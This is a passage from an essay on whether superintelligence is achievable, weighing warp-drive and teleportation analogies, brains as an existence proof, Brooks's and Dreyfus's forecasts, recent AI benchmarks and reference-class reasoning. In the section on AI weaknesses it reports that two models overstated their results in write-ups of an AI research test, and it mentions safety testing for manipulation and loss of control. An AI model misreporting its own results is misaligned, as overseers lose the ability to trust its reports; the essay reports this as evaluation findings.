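3. Bob's particle is now in one of four states: the original, the original with the sign of β reversed, the original with 0 and 1 swapped, or the original with both changes. Alice's result determines which.
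4. Alice sends Bob her result, which takes two ordinary bits, by telephone or radio.
5. Bob undoes the change, if there was one. His particle now has the state that Alice's had.

No matter has travelled from Alice to Bob. Alice's particle has lost its original state, so the procedure moves the state without copying it. Until her message arrives, Bob doesn't know which correction to make and his particle looks random, so no information has travelled faster than light. Physicists in Innsbruck carried out the procedure with photons in 1997. Twenty years later a Chinese team did it between the ground and a satellite, over distances of up to 1,400 kilometres.

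A person contains nearly 10²⁸ atoms. Teleporting one would require the right atoms at the receiving station, a vast supply of entangled particles delivered in advance, and a way to measure a whole body as precisely as laboratories measure one photon. In *The Physics of Star Trek* (1995), physicist Lawrence Krauss estimated that just describing the atoms, at one kilobyte each, would take about 10²⁸ kilobytes. Sending that much data at a trillion bytes a second would take roughly 300 billion years, more than twenty times the age of the universe.

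Perhaps a teleporter doesn't need to reproduce the traveller's exact quantum state, and a good enough record of where the atoms go would do. An ordinary scan might then be enough, and the original could survive it, which raises the question of whether the original or the copy is the traveller. The amount of data would still be enormous.

So no known law forbids teleporting a person, as long as the trip is no faster than light. The main obstacle is the number of atoms in a body. The number of connections between nerve cells in a human brain is far smaller, something like 10¹⁴. Recording the strength of each one in a single byte would take about 100 terabytes, which fits on a few hard drives. A brain surely contains more relevant detail than that, and a recording isn't a working mind. But even a million times as much data would be more than ten orders of magnitude short of Krauss's figure.

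### Brains as an existence proof

The usual reply to comparisons with warp drives is that intelligence already exists. An existence proof is something already in the world that shows a thing can exist, as birds showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible. For AI the argument runs:

1. Human brains have general intelligence.
2. Brains are physical objects that obey the laws of physics.
3. So the laws of physics allow a physical object to have general intelligence.
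4. Nothing in the world does the same for warp drives.

The last premise needs a small qualification, because nature does supply some ingredients of a warp drive. Cosmic expansion separates distant galaxies faster than light, but it isn't confined to a bubble that someone could ride in. The Casimir effect involves negative energy, though only a minute amount. Nobody has found a natural warp bubble, whereas there are about eight billion working human brains.

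People who believe that an immaterial soul does the thinking will reject the second premise, but few well-known critics of AI risk argue on that basis. The effects of brain injuries and anaesthetics also make it hard to believe that the physical brain plays no part in thinking.

More serious objections concern what follows from the third step. The fact that a physical object can be intelligent doesn't show that a computer can be. In 2014 Brooks, who made the warp-drive comparison a year later, questioned whether computation is the right way to understand the brain. People have often likened the brain to the most impressive machinery of their time, such as hydraulic systems and telephone exchanges. Brooks suspected that the computer is the latest of these metaphors and will one day look as quaint as the others.

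He may be right about brains, but a machine can do a job without doing it the way nature does, just as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. A computer could also simulate what brain cells do, whether or not the cells themselves compute, because computers can apparently approximate the known laws of physics to any desired accuracy.

The mathematician Roger Penrose disagrees. He argues that mathematicians can see the truth of statements that no fixed set of rules could prove, so the brain must use undiscovered physics that computers can't imitate. Most scientists who have considered this reject it, partly because mathematicians make mistakes and so may not have the infallible insight the argument requires. If Penrose is right, general intelligence would still be physically possible, but building it would take a new kind of machine.

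The philosopher John Searle objected that a simulated mind might not really think, just as a simulated storm gets no one wet. This objection, like Floridi's dishwasher example, is about whether a machine understands rather than what it can do. A simulated calculation still gives the right answer, and cognitive tasks usually produce information too, such as a proof or a plan.

A better worry is that a simulated brain might run too slowly. If the only way to simulate a brain were to track every molecule, one second of thought might occupy all the world's computers for an impractically long time. But a brain itself runs on about 20 watts, less than many laptop chargers supply, so physics permits general intelligence at low power in at least one material. It remains unclear whether silicon can be as efficient.

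### From human to superhuman

The existence proof covers only human-level intelligence, because nobody has observed a superintelligence. People who take AI risk seriously usually answer that nature's best example needn't be the limit. A peregrine falcon can dive at over 300 kilometres an hour, and in 1976 an American SR-71 aircraft flew more than ten times as fast.

This is another argument by analogy, so it has to pass the same test as the critics' comparisons. Aircraft became faster than birds because engines deliver far more power than muscles, and speed depends on power. Computers have similar advantages over brains. A nerve signal travels at 120 metres a second at most, while signals between computers can travel at a large fraction of the speed of light. A data centre can also be far larger than a brain, which has to fit inside a skull small enough for birth. It is still uncertain whether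 size and speed limit intelligence the way power limits flight.

Speed and numbers clearly do matter for some purposes. Suppose engineers built a machine exactly as clever as a very good scientist. If it ran a hundred times as fast, it would do a century's thinking in a year. Its owners could also make a thousand copies of it. None of the copies would have a thought that a human couldn't, but together they would outperform any individual at most work where time is the main constraint. Experiments would slow them down, because cells would grow no faster than they do now.

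Some tasks leave no room for improvement. A child can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, and even a superintelligence could not beat a perfect player. Weather forecasts lose their value after a couple of weeks, however good the forecaster, because tiny errors in the starting data grow so quickly. Superintelligence requires a wide margin over the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, so it is feasible only if few tasks are like these, which is probably the case. Human brains evolved with slow cells and a limited food supply, and it would be a strange coincidence if they had still reached the limits set by physics. That is a good reason to expect that superintelligence is possible, but it is weaker than an existence proof.

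### Could learning it be too hard?

Even if a machine could be intelligent, the current way of building one might never work. Developers train a program to find the rules of thought from examples instead of writing the rules out themselves. Iris van Rooij and colleagues argued in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024) that nobody can reach human-like intelligence this way in a practical amount of time. They accept that thinking may be a kind of computation, so their argument is compatible with the existence proof.

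They imagined an engineer with every advantage, including perfect data about what people do in different situations and any learning method she likes. She has to find a program of limited size that behaves as a person might, and the program needs to do only slightly better than chance. They argued that a method that could always find such a program efficiently could also efficiently solve what are called NP-hard problems, which most computer scientists believe no method can do. If that belief is correct, the time needed grows faster than any fixed power of the size of the problem, so more computing power would soon stop helping.

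*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) identifies a gap in the proof. The proof is introduced as a result about learning from human behaviour, but it allows the examples to follow any pattern that a computer can generate efficiently. It therefore shows at most that no method can learn every such pattern efficiently. Similarly, a locksmith who can't quickly open every possible lock may still be able to open yours. Human behaviour is one particular pattern, and presumably a fairly regular one, since people in similar situations tend to do similar things.

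The gap seems to invalidate the proof as it stands. To repair it, someone would have to define mathematically what distinguishes human behaviour from other patterns, which nobody knows how to do, and then show that human behaviour is still too hard to learn. By its own account, the reply doesn't show that learning human-level intelligence is practical. Even a repaired proof would rule out only one method. Engineers could still try to design intelligence directly or copy the structure of the brain, though both look difficult.

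### Fusion power and gold from lead

An existence proof can be sound and still be of little use to an engineer. The Sun shows that nuclear fusion, the joining of light atomic nuclei, releases energy. Arthur Eddington suggested in 1920 that fusion powers the stars. People later set off fusion in the hydrogen bomb, but as of late 2026 no power station runs on it.

In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California got more energy out of a fusion reaction than its lasers had delivered to the fuel. By 2025 it had produced 8.6 megajoules from 2.1 megajoules of laser light, about four times as much. But the lasers draw about 300 megajoules from the grid for each shot. Several companies are building fusion machines and hope to sell electricity within a few years. ITER, the large international reactor under construction in France, is not due to run on its full fuel mixture until 2039 under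 its 2024 schedule.

The Sun proves that fusion happens, but not that it can work at the size of a power station, and engineers can't copy the Sun's method. Its own gravity holds the fuel together, and its core produces only about as much heat per cubic metre as a compost heap. Both work for the Sun because it is enormous. A power station has to get much more heat from each cubic metre, so the most common fusion reactor designs heat their fuel to about ten times the temperature of the Sun's core and hold it in place with magnets.

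Gold can be made from other metals, but the cost is prohibitive. A lead nucleus has 82 protons and a gold nucleus has 79, so removing three protons from lead turns it into gold, as the alchemists wanted. Physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, reported in 2025 that this happens in their accelerator when lead nuclei narrowly miss each other at nearly the speed of light. Between 2015 and 2018 these near misses produced about 86 billion gold nuclei, which weighed 29 trillionths of a gram in total and lasted a fraction of a second. The chemist Glenn Seaborg, who helped make gold from bismuth in 1980, estimated that his method would cost more than a quadrillion dollars an ounce.

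Human brains are a more encouraging example than either of these. They run on very little power, consist of common elements and work at body temperature. They are also small, so an engineer who wants general intelligence doesn't face the Sun's problem of scale. But neuroscientists still can't explain in detail how brains work. People watched birds for thousands of years before they built an aeroplane, so having a natural example doesn't mean engineers can soon copy it.

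## Whether present AI work leads to superintelligence

Brooks's comparison with engines and warp drives assumes that a machine can keep improving without getting closer to a more ambitious goal, which is certainly possible. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the same complaint about AI fifty years earlier, so his version can be checked against what has happened since.

### Climbing a tree to reach the Moon

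*Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965), a report for the RAND Corporation, described a pattern in AI research of quick early success followed by unexpected difficulty. Government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation and had mostly learned how complicated language is. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Three years later, a program he had helped write lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice.

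According to Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Dreyfus took the term "first-step fallacy" from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. The fallacy is to assume that a continuous path leads from the first AI programs to true AI, so that any improvement, however trivial, brings it nearer. Two AI researchers had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied that by this definition the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards a flight to the Moon. His brother Stuart, an engineer, made the same joke about a monkey.

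Dreyfus also explained why he thought AI researchers' methods would not take them much further. Chess programs worked by "counting out", or trying possible moves and replies one after another. The number of positions multiplies with every move, so this soon becomes unmanageable. Human players start by "zeroing in" on a promising part of the board. They notice an undefended rook, for example, without checking every piece in turn. Dreyfus thought that digital computers could only count out. He argued that real progress on the harder kinds of thinking would need a completely different kind of computer, and that the only known example was the brain.

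Hubert Dreyfus was right about the programs of the 1960s but wrong about digital computers. Herbert Simon's deadline for a computer chess champion passed without one. But in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, a digital computer, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, mostly by "counting out", or searching through possible moves, on an enormous scale. Twenty years later, Google DeepMind's AlphaZero, also digital, did something more like "zeroing in", because it had learned which moves deserved attention. This let it beat a leading conventional program while examining about 80,000 positions a second, compared with its opponent's 70 million.

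Dreyfus's opponents were no more cautious than he was. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, mocked him for arguing that a computer-controlled arm could not move fast enough to play ping-pong. Papert was right that this was a poor argument, but it was 2024 before a Google DeepMind robot won 13 of 29 matches against human players. People landed on the Moon less than four years after Dreyfus's essay, but they got there with rockets, and tree climbing had not helped.

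### How to tell a route from a dead end

Dreyfus wondered whether AI researchers were on a continuum, where progress might merely get harder, or facing a gap, like a man trying to reach the moon by climbing a tree. A reasonable test is whether some measure applies to both a field's present systems and its goal, and whether the systems keep scoring higher on it as people work.

Treetops and the Moon can both be measured by height above the ground, but the tallest known tree is about 116 metres high and the Moon is some 384,000 kilometres away, so someone climbing a tree soon stops getting closer. Fuel efficiency is not a shared measure for engines and warp drives, because a warp drive isn't simply a very efficient engine. Speed applies to both, and it has risen enormously, with NASA's Parker Solar Probe reaching about 690,000 kilometres an hour. That is still less than a thousandth of the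 speed of light, which no amount of ordinary propulsion will let a spacecraft exceed.

The definition of superintelligence implies measuring how many cognitive tasks a machine does better than the best humans, and by how much. Nobody can test every cognitive task, so researchers use benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems with a fixed way of scoring them. Benchmarks can be misleading because, as Mitchell points out, AI systems often learn shortcuts, statistical patterns that give the right answers for the wrong reasons. By 2021 machines had outscored people on several tests of "reading comprehension", though they could not read as well as people.

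A measure that has been rising may also be about to stop rising, which was the point of Floridi's joke about turkeys. In a 2015 Edge essay that MIRI excerpts, the physicist Neil Gershenfeld wrote that AI was already reaching that point. That was a reasonable expectation, but more than a decade of rapid progress followed.

The most convincing evidence that present AI work leads to superintelligence would be AI improving on several quite different measures, all hard to satisfy with shortcuts, well past the point where informed critics expected progress to stop. Brooks is a useful critic to check progress against because he wrote down what he expected.

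### What Brooks expected in 2014

Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014) is an essay that Brooks published in November of that year, two months before he mentioned warp drives. He made three claims about what was coming:

1. It is a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years".
2. With spectacular luck, AI will have the intentionality of a lizard within 30 years, which means by 2044. It will probably not be aware of people in any serious way.
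3. Deep learning can pick out things in videos that correlate with cats, but it hardly helps a machine to know what a cat is, or that cats are more like dogs than like salamanders.

Brooks's claim about cats has proved the least accurate. Today's language models use deep learning, and they can recognise a cat in a photograph, explain that cats and dogs are mammals while salamanders are amphibians, and work out what would follow if cats laid eggs. Brooks had said that deep learning would not help a machine explain how it knows something or reason about what would happen if its knowledge were false. Models now do both, though their explanations of how they reached an answer are not always accurate. Someone could still deny that they really know anything, as Floridi probably would, but most of the abilities Brooks said were missing can be tested by observing what a machine does.

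The lizard claim is harder to judge because nobody has a scale for intentionality. Brooks seems to have meant having goals and acting on them. In 2014 he thought the most intentional robot in the world was perhaps the Roomba, a vacuum cleaner made by a company he had co-founded. The Roomba has no concept of people or houses. AI agents, programs that carry out many steps on their own, can now pursue a goal for hours. *Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon* (Weale, Yang and Biernat, 2026) describes a Google model that worked alone for 11 hours to find out what was slowing down a large piece of software. The engineers kept two of its changes and rejected four, and the overnight work cut the time taken by one slow step by about 40 percent in long sessions. A lizard couldn't do this work, but it can feed itself and escape from predators for years without human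 help, which no robot does.

Brooks expected something like a lizard first because of how animals evolved. In a 1990 paper quoted in Buteau's *lessons from rodney brooks*, he called human beings an existence proof of intelligent entities and thought engineers could learn from how long each stage of evolution took. Evolution took far longer to produce animals that move and perceive well than to get from those animals to people who do algebra. Brooks inferred that moving and perceiving are the hard part and that reasoning would be fairly easy once machines could do both.

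He may be right about which part is hard, but AI has not developed in that order. Mitchell describes Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, in which computers do well at checkers and intelligence tests but badly at what a one-year-old can do. A machine can therefore be worse than a lizard at getting around a garden but better than most mathematicians at proving theorems. Because superintelligence is defined by cognitive tasks, failing to match the lizard is little evidence of how far AI is from superintelligence.

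Brooks's claim about malevolent AI covers a few hundred years, so it can't be confirmed yet. It also leaves out AI that could be dangerous without being malevolent. Brooks said a malevolent AI would need a direct understanding of the world, hands or other tools that could outdo people's, and enough understanding of humans to outwit them. He thought each of these would be much harder than getting an aircraft to land on a branch like a bird, which had taken engineers more than a century. Robot hands are still poor, but an AI that can write and run programs does have tools, and AI developers now take the other abilities seriously enough to test for them. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has one section on harmful manipulation and another on loss of control.

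Brooks's guess that human-level AI would take centuries also conflicts with his own view that nobody knows when it will arrive. He wrote that the time scale was "a completely open question", and cited a review of past forecasts as evidence that people just guess.

### How Brooks scores himself

Brooks deserves credit for grading his own predictions in public. On January 1, 2018, he published a list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050. In his eighth review, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), he concludes that they have held up pretty well and that he was, if anything, a little too optimistic.

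Brooks had predicted that the next big thing in AI after deep learning would appear between 2023 and 2027 and would come from work already published. Large language models fit that prediction, since the key paper had come out in 2017, though Brooks says he had no idea what the big thing would be. He was also right to be cautious about robots. None could handle the steps and clutter of an ordinary home, put a parcel inside the front door, or help a frail person get in and out of bed, wash, and use the toilet.

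Some of his predictions were too optimistic. He had expected people to be using a conversational agent with a long-term memory by 2025 and thought there might be a colony on Mars as early as 2036. He now doubts that anyone will settle there before 2050. He was too pessimistic about SpaceX, and was most surprised that it took its Falcon 9 rocket from 46 launches to 582 in eight years.

By the summer of 2026, Brooks was confident enough to settle seven more of his predictions before their dates. Two of them concerned robots, and he writes in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that he had seen no real progress towards either. The predictions still open are for an AI with an ongoing existence at the level of a mouse (no earlier than 2030), a robot that seems as intelligent and attentive as a dog (no earlier than 2048), and one that understands people as well as a six-year-old does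 (no earlier than 2050).

This record on robots is impressive and relevant to anyone who expects a humanoid household robot soon, but it is much weaker evidence about superintelligence. Most of the predictions give only the earliest year something will happen, so only unexpectedly fast progress could prove them wrong. The list also omits proving theorems and writing software, two of the areas where AI has improved most.

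Brooks also has a category called "hemming and hawing", for things that seem to have arrived but fall short of what people promised. His example is Waymo's driverless taxis, which still get help from remote staff. Such a category could make it too easy for a forecaster to claim he was right, but Brooks counted Waymo's taxis when judging his prediction about how soon driverless taxis would reach fifty American cities, which made it harder for him to be right.

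In his August 2026 post *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks argues that people confuse the speed of hype with the speed of everything else. He estimates that a new research idea takes ten to twenty years to become a solid laboratory demonstration. Even software typically takes another twenty years or more to spread, and reshaping the economy takes over fifty. When a reader suggested that AI might shorten these times, he replied that people always think their own time is different.

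That argument is about how fast a technology spreads, which matters a lot for jobs but less for AI risk, because a single company could have a dangerous system in one data centre long before most businesses had adopted the technology. The post also gives a fuller history of neural networks than his warp-drive essay did. The first mathematical model of a neuron appeared in 1943 and the version still in use in 1960. Deep learning's breakthrough came in 2012, and today's language models followed about a decade later. The early research did lead to something important, though many experts couldn't tell that it would.

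### How far AI has come

AI has made its most dramatic progress in mathematics. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very difficult problems run by the AI research group Epoch AI. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest part, in July 2025, the best AI scored about 5 percent. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent on a revised version, as the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

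AI has also helped settle problems that nobody had solved before, where it could not have relied on known answers. In October 2026, OpenAI released its AI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a claim about how hard it is to find even roughly the best solution to certain problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson discusses the proof in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). Later that month, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, another central assumption of computer science, as Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which was probably the best-known open problem in mathematics, followed in November.

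Shortcuts can't explain these results, because there were no known answers to imitate and a computer can check each step of a formal proof. In 1957 Simon also predicted that a computer would prove an important new theorem within ten years. Dreyfus was right to call that premature, but the digital computers he doubted have now proved such a theorem.

Progress in software has also been fast. Agents often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9 percent on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software faults. In *Import AI 455*, Clark (2026) considers this about as high as the test can usefully measure, because benchmarks contain errors. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he has an interest in the result, but he also has a good view of how programmers work. He reports that most people he meets at the leading AI companies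 now code entirely through AI.

Scores on ordinary office work are much lower but also rising. The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI can complete whole freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, animations and data analysis. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, reports that the best success rate rose from 2.5 percent in October 2025 to 16.1 percent in July 2026.

Language models have improved within months at learning from experience, which Brooks saw as a serious weakness. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that AI struggled to get better at a complex board game by playing it. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* reports that three newer models have since improved substantially over ten games. That is still a long way from a mouse's ongoing existence.

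AI is also speeding up some of the work of improving AI. In a pilot experiment reported in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that measures AI abilities, randomly assigned people one of two models and gave them eight hours to make an AI training program run faster. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight.

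The definition of superintelligence covers proofs, programs and research, and machines have gone from poor to excellent at some of these within a few years. This progress makes it hard to argue that present work is like breeding horses or tuning engines. Whether it will continue is less certain, partly because the tests are becoming less useful. A test on which AI already scores 97 percent can't show much more improvement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

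### What AI still does badly

The same models do noticeably worse when the work is messy. Epoch AI gave them tasks its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded their work by the standards it applies to people. The best two models met about 65 percent of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Newer versions also fell short, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, with none of six models meeting the standard for an employee.

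Hong and colleagues give some reasons why benchmark scores overstate how much useful work AI can do. Benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models specifically to score well on the benchmarks. A proof is unusually easy to grade because it is either valid or not, while the quality of a research plan is much harder to judge. Some of AI's best results may therefore come from the kinds of work that best suit its training.

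AI models are also weak at inventing new ideas for AI itself. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one, which lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The tested models had never seen the paper about the human method, and they could run experiments costing thousands of dollars. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both overstated their results in their write-ups.

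The test covered only one method and two models, so the exact percentages don't mean much. It still matters because an AI that could invent training methods as well as people do might find whatever idea is missing on the way to superintelligence. For now, people have to find most such ideas. That could slow progress, but it doesn't rule out a route to superintelligence, since people found the earlier ideas too.

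The evidence from inside the companies is mixed. In October 2026 Google reported "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" from its own AI. Parts of the research were becoming automated, but humans remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) adds that about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and that the company's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), from The News International, reports that the following month the lab's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. Recursive self-improvement means AI helping to build its successors.

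These two statements may be compatible. AI could contribute a lot to each new model while progress continues at its usual pace, if each advance is harder to find than the last. Things may also have changed between the report and the interview. If the statements do conflict, the report should probably count for more, because it is based on measurements, while a company's chief has an obvious reason to sound impressive in an interview. But a company may also prefer to report in its safety documents that nothing alarming has happened yet.

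The measures show a route to machines that outperform the best people at many cognitive tasks, but not that the same methods will work for nearly all of them. Progress is most likely to stall on long projects, judgment about which problems are worth solving, and truly new methods. Someone who expects superintelligence to take decades can reasonably point to these gaps. But the gaps are specific, and AI has made measurable progress on some of them within the past year, while there has been no such progress on a warp drive's need for negative energy.

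### Rutherford's moonshine

People who think a missing idea might not delay AI for centuries often tell a story about nuclear physics. Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, told it in 2014, partly in answer to Brooks.

On September 11, 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, gave a speech about splitting atoms, which physicists did by firing particles such as protons at them. A hit could release more energy than the proton had carried, but nearly all the protons missed, so the process used far more energy than it produced. Rutherford said that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine".

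The next day Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, was crossing a street near Russell Square when he thought of a way round the problem. Neutrons, which James Chadwick had discovered the year before, have no electric charge, so a nucleus doesn't repel them as it repels protons. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, those two could split two more atoms, which would release four neutrons, and so on. This nuclear chain reaction would continue without anyone firing a new particle at each atom.

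Rutherford was right about protons, but he wrongly dismissed every method because the one he knew had failed. Someone might make the same mistake by concluding from the limits of language models that human-level AI is impossible. The story shows that even the world's leading expert can be wrong to rule something out, and that the missing idea can turn up within a day.

When Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, he didn't know which element would sustain one, and nobody did until after uranium fission was discovered in December 1938. In March 1939 he showed that uranium releases the extra neutrons a chain reaction needs. The first reactor ran in December 1942, so it took more than nine years to get from the idea to a reactor, which is still much less than a few hundred years.

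People also remember this story because of how it ended. In 1989, two chemists claimed to have achieved nuclear fusion in a jar at room temperature, and many physicists correctly dismissed the claim within weeks. Russell said that his story didn't prove AI would be a disaster. Experts can be too hopeful as well. In 1957, Simon knew as much about AI as anyone, but the computer chess champion he predicted arrived thirty years late.

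## Which class of past cases AI belongs to

Rutherford was too skeptical about nuclear energy, and Simon was too optimistic about computer chess. Anyone who wants to learn from such cases has to decide which of them today's AI forecasts resemble. Collecting more cases doesn't settle this, because people can support either view by listing failed predictions or inventions that changed the world.

### John Smith's chances

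In the nineteenth century, the logician John Venn asked how likely it was that John Smith, a fifty-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis, would live to sixty-one. Suppose that 70 percent of Englishmen of fifty lived that long, but only 20 percent of people with tuberculosis did. Smith belonged to both classes and to many others, such as people with his job or people on his street. Each class had its own base rate, and nothing about Smith showed which one to use, a difficulty known as the reference class problem.

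Hans Reichenbach, the twentieth-century philosopher who named the problem, recommended using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. This makes sense for Smith, because his illness matters. But narrower classes contain fewer people, and a doctor might have good figures for fifty-year-old Englishmen and for people with consumption but none for fifty-year-old Englishmen with consumption. For superintelligence, the narrowest class is superintelligence itself, which has no past cases.

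Hájek argues that this problem affects the other main theories of probability as well as the theory that a probability is a frequency. Someone who thinks of a probability as a degree of belief, for example, still needs a reason to settle on 20 percent rather than 70, and so has to decide which evidence about Smith is relevant.

Insurers can work around the reference class problem because they insure thousands of people and need to be right only on average. Forecasters of superintelligence have only a single case to predict. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) argues that making many predictions at once eases the problem, although statistics alone can't solve it for an individual case.

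### Where the outside view has worked

The best evidence for the outside view comes from situations where hardly anyone would argue about the class. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, by Kahneman and Lovallo, describes a textbook project in which a colleague who knew about similar teams also had to say whether this team was any better. *Major projects* (2013) quotes his answer that he could think of nothing "that distinguishes us favorably" and that the team's resources were slightly below average. The team carried on anyway. Kahneman recalls in McKinsey Quarterly that the education ministry had lost enthusiasm by the time the book was ready, and that nobody ever used it.

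Experiments on smaller projects have given similar results. Yudkowsky (2010), in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, mentions Japanese students who expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline and finished one day before it. When researchers asked when they had finished similar work, the students said one day before the deadline. That answer, without adjustment, would have been an accurate forecast.

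Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI and was one of the first people to warn about superintelligence, accepts these results. He compares them to drawing another ball from a barrel after seeing many balls from the same barrel. He argues that the method works when the new case differs from the old ones no more than they differ from each other. A student's next essay meets that condition, but superintelligence may not, because it could differ from the steam engine more than the steam engine differs from the telephone.

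### A game of tennis

Yudkowsky was taking part in an argument on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning where many members took AI risk seriously. A user called taw had started it with *Reference class of the unclassreferenceable* (2010), which accused them of ignoring the outside view. The post put their beliefs into several classes:

- Beliefs in a coming new world, good or evil, had a success rate of 0 percent.
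- Beliefs in almost omnipotent beings also had a success rate of 0 percent.
- Predictions based on technology that "isn't even remotely here" had a success rate that was perhaps above zero but "ridiculously tiny".

The singularity, a time when machine intelligence transforms the world, therefore deserved a very low probability. So did cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them later. Readers could look for a class in which these ideas did well, but taw doubted they would find one. The post gave no counts for any class.

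Yudkowsky replied in the comments that taw's rule amounted to saying that nothing ever happens for the first time, which would have ruled out the Wright brothers' aeroplane. He then put taw's scepticism into a class he had made up, "beliefs the future will be just like the past", and gave it a success rate of zero too. He called this kind of argument reference class tennis. Each side responds with a class that favours its own conclusion, and neither learns anything about AI.

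Another commenter brought up perpetual motion machines, which nobody has ever built and nobody should expect. Someone replied that people think these machines are impossible because of physics, not because past attempts failed. Physics also gives a reason to doubt warp drives, which would need negative energy, so a critic of warp drives hardly needs a reference class. A critic who can't point to a similar obstacle for AI shouldn't dismiss it with the same confidence.

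A user called Roko gave the most useful explanation of why reference classes work. Grouping things by visible features also tends to group them by hidden features, which determine what happens. Cryonics looks like religion if the visible feature is a promise of very long life, but more like heart transplants if the feature is a medical procedure with a scientific theory behind it. Another user suggested a class of technologies that reverse what used to count as death, such as resuscitation, then criticised his own suggestion because his examples all involved the heart, which is basically a pump, while cryonics has to preserve a brain.

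The outside view had some successes over longer periods too. One commenter pointed out that people feared running out of coal in the 1890s and food in the 1960s, and that anyone who ignored the details and assumed the usual growth of 2 or 3 percent a year would have done well. Yudkowsky thought these examples might be cherry-picked, and asked how well the same method would have predicted nuclear weapons or the Moon landing.

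Another of his opponents, the economist Robin Hanson, was more careful and had put the singularity in a very different class. Hanson counted perhaps four occasions when something began to grow much faster than anything before it. Animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years, the population of human hunters every 230,000 years, and the population of farmers every 860 years. The industrial economy eventually doubled about every 15 years. Extrapolating from these jumps, Hanson estimated that the next kind of growth would have a doubling time of one or two weeks.

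Hanson and taw both took the outside view, but Hanson concluded that the world might change faster than ever before, while taw concluded that it wouldn't change much. Hanson's class is better because he said what he was counting and gave figures. But it has only four members, and they have very little in common apart from growth. Yudkowsky said that if he had to choose a class, he would choose the origin of life and the start of human design, which suggest an even greater change. He added that whatever happened, people would say afterwards that it had obviously resembled the cases with the same outcome.

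Yudkowsky's main complaint was that "outside view" had become a way to end a discussion. Hanson had warned readers to expect excuses for treating the next jump as an exception, and Yudkowsky thought this made any detailed argument about AI look like vanity. Hanson found that unfair, because he had spent far more time on Yudkowsky's arguments than most people had. He also asked how well other people had done when they reasoned with abstractions such as "intelligence" and "self-improving". That is a good question, because Yudkowsky preferred to reason from causes, and a causal story about something new can go wrong without anyone noticing. Yudkowsky also sensibly suggested listing the past events without their labels to see how much they still seem to show about AI.

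In 2021 the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo proposed giving up the term "outside view". He had seen people use it for extrapolating trends, deferring to experts, and feeling that an idea sounded weird. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class, so the rest were getting credit from experiments that had tested a different method. He advised people to name the method they were actually using. That seems like good advice for the warp-drive comparison, which people sometimes present as a lesson from history when it is closer to a feeling that AI sounds like science fiction.

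Reference classes can be useful despite the tennis complaint. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, a 2023 collection of possible classes for AI disasters, Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others and that the spread of their base rates can suggest a reasonable range. The spread also shows what someone has to believe to reach a given answer. People who compare AI to the arrival of humans among other animals, for example, will be much more worried than people who compare it to a new consumer product. Freitas-Groff treats these figures as the start of a discussion, which answers Yudkowsky's main complaint. But the spread depends on which classes somebody thought of, so a range of 1 to 20 percent doesn't mean the true answer is probably inside it.

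### Is it a religion?

In *The Myth Of AI*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2014) classed AI with religion. He argued that people in technology reject traditional religion and then re-create its superstitions. In his view, they await a threshold that resembles the end of days, followed by a supremely powerful being that everyone should hold in terrified awe. They also have something like a priesthood, he wrote, because the people who own the computers profit from everyone else's contributions. Automatic translation, for example, depended on examples taken every day from millions of human translators who received nothing for them.

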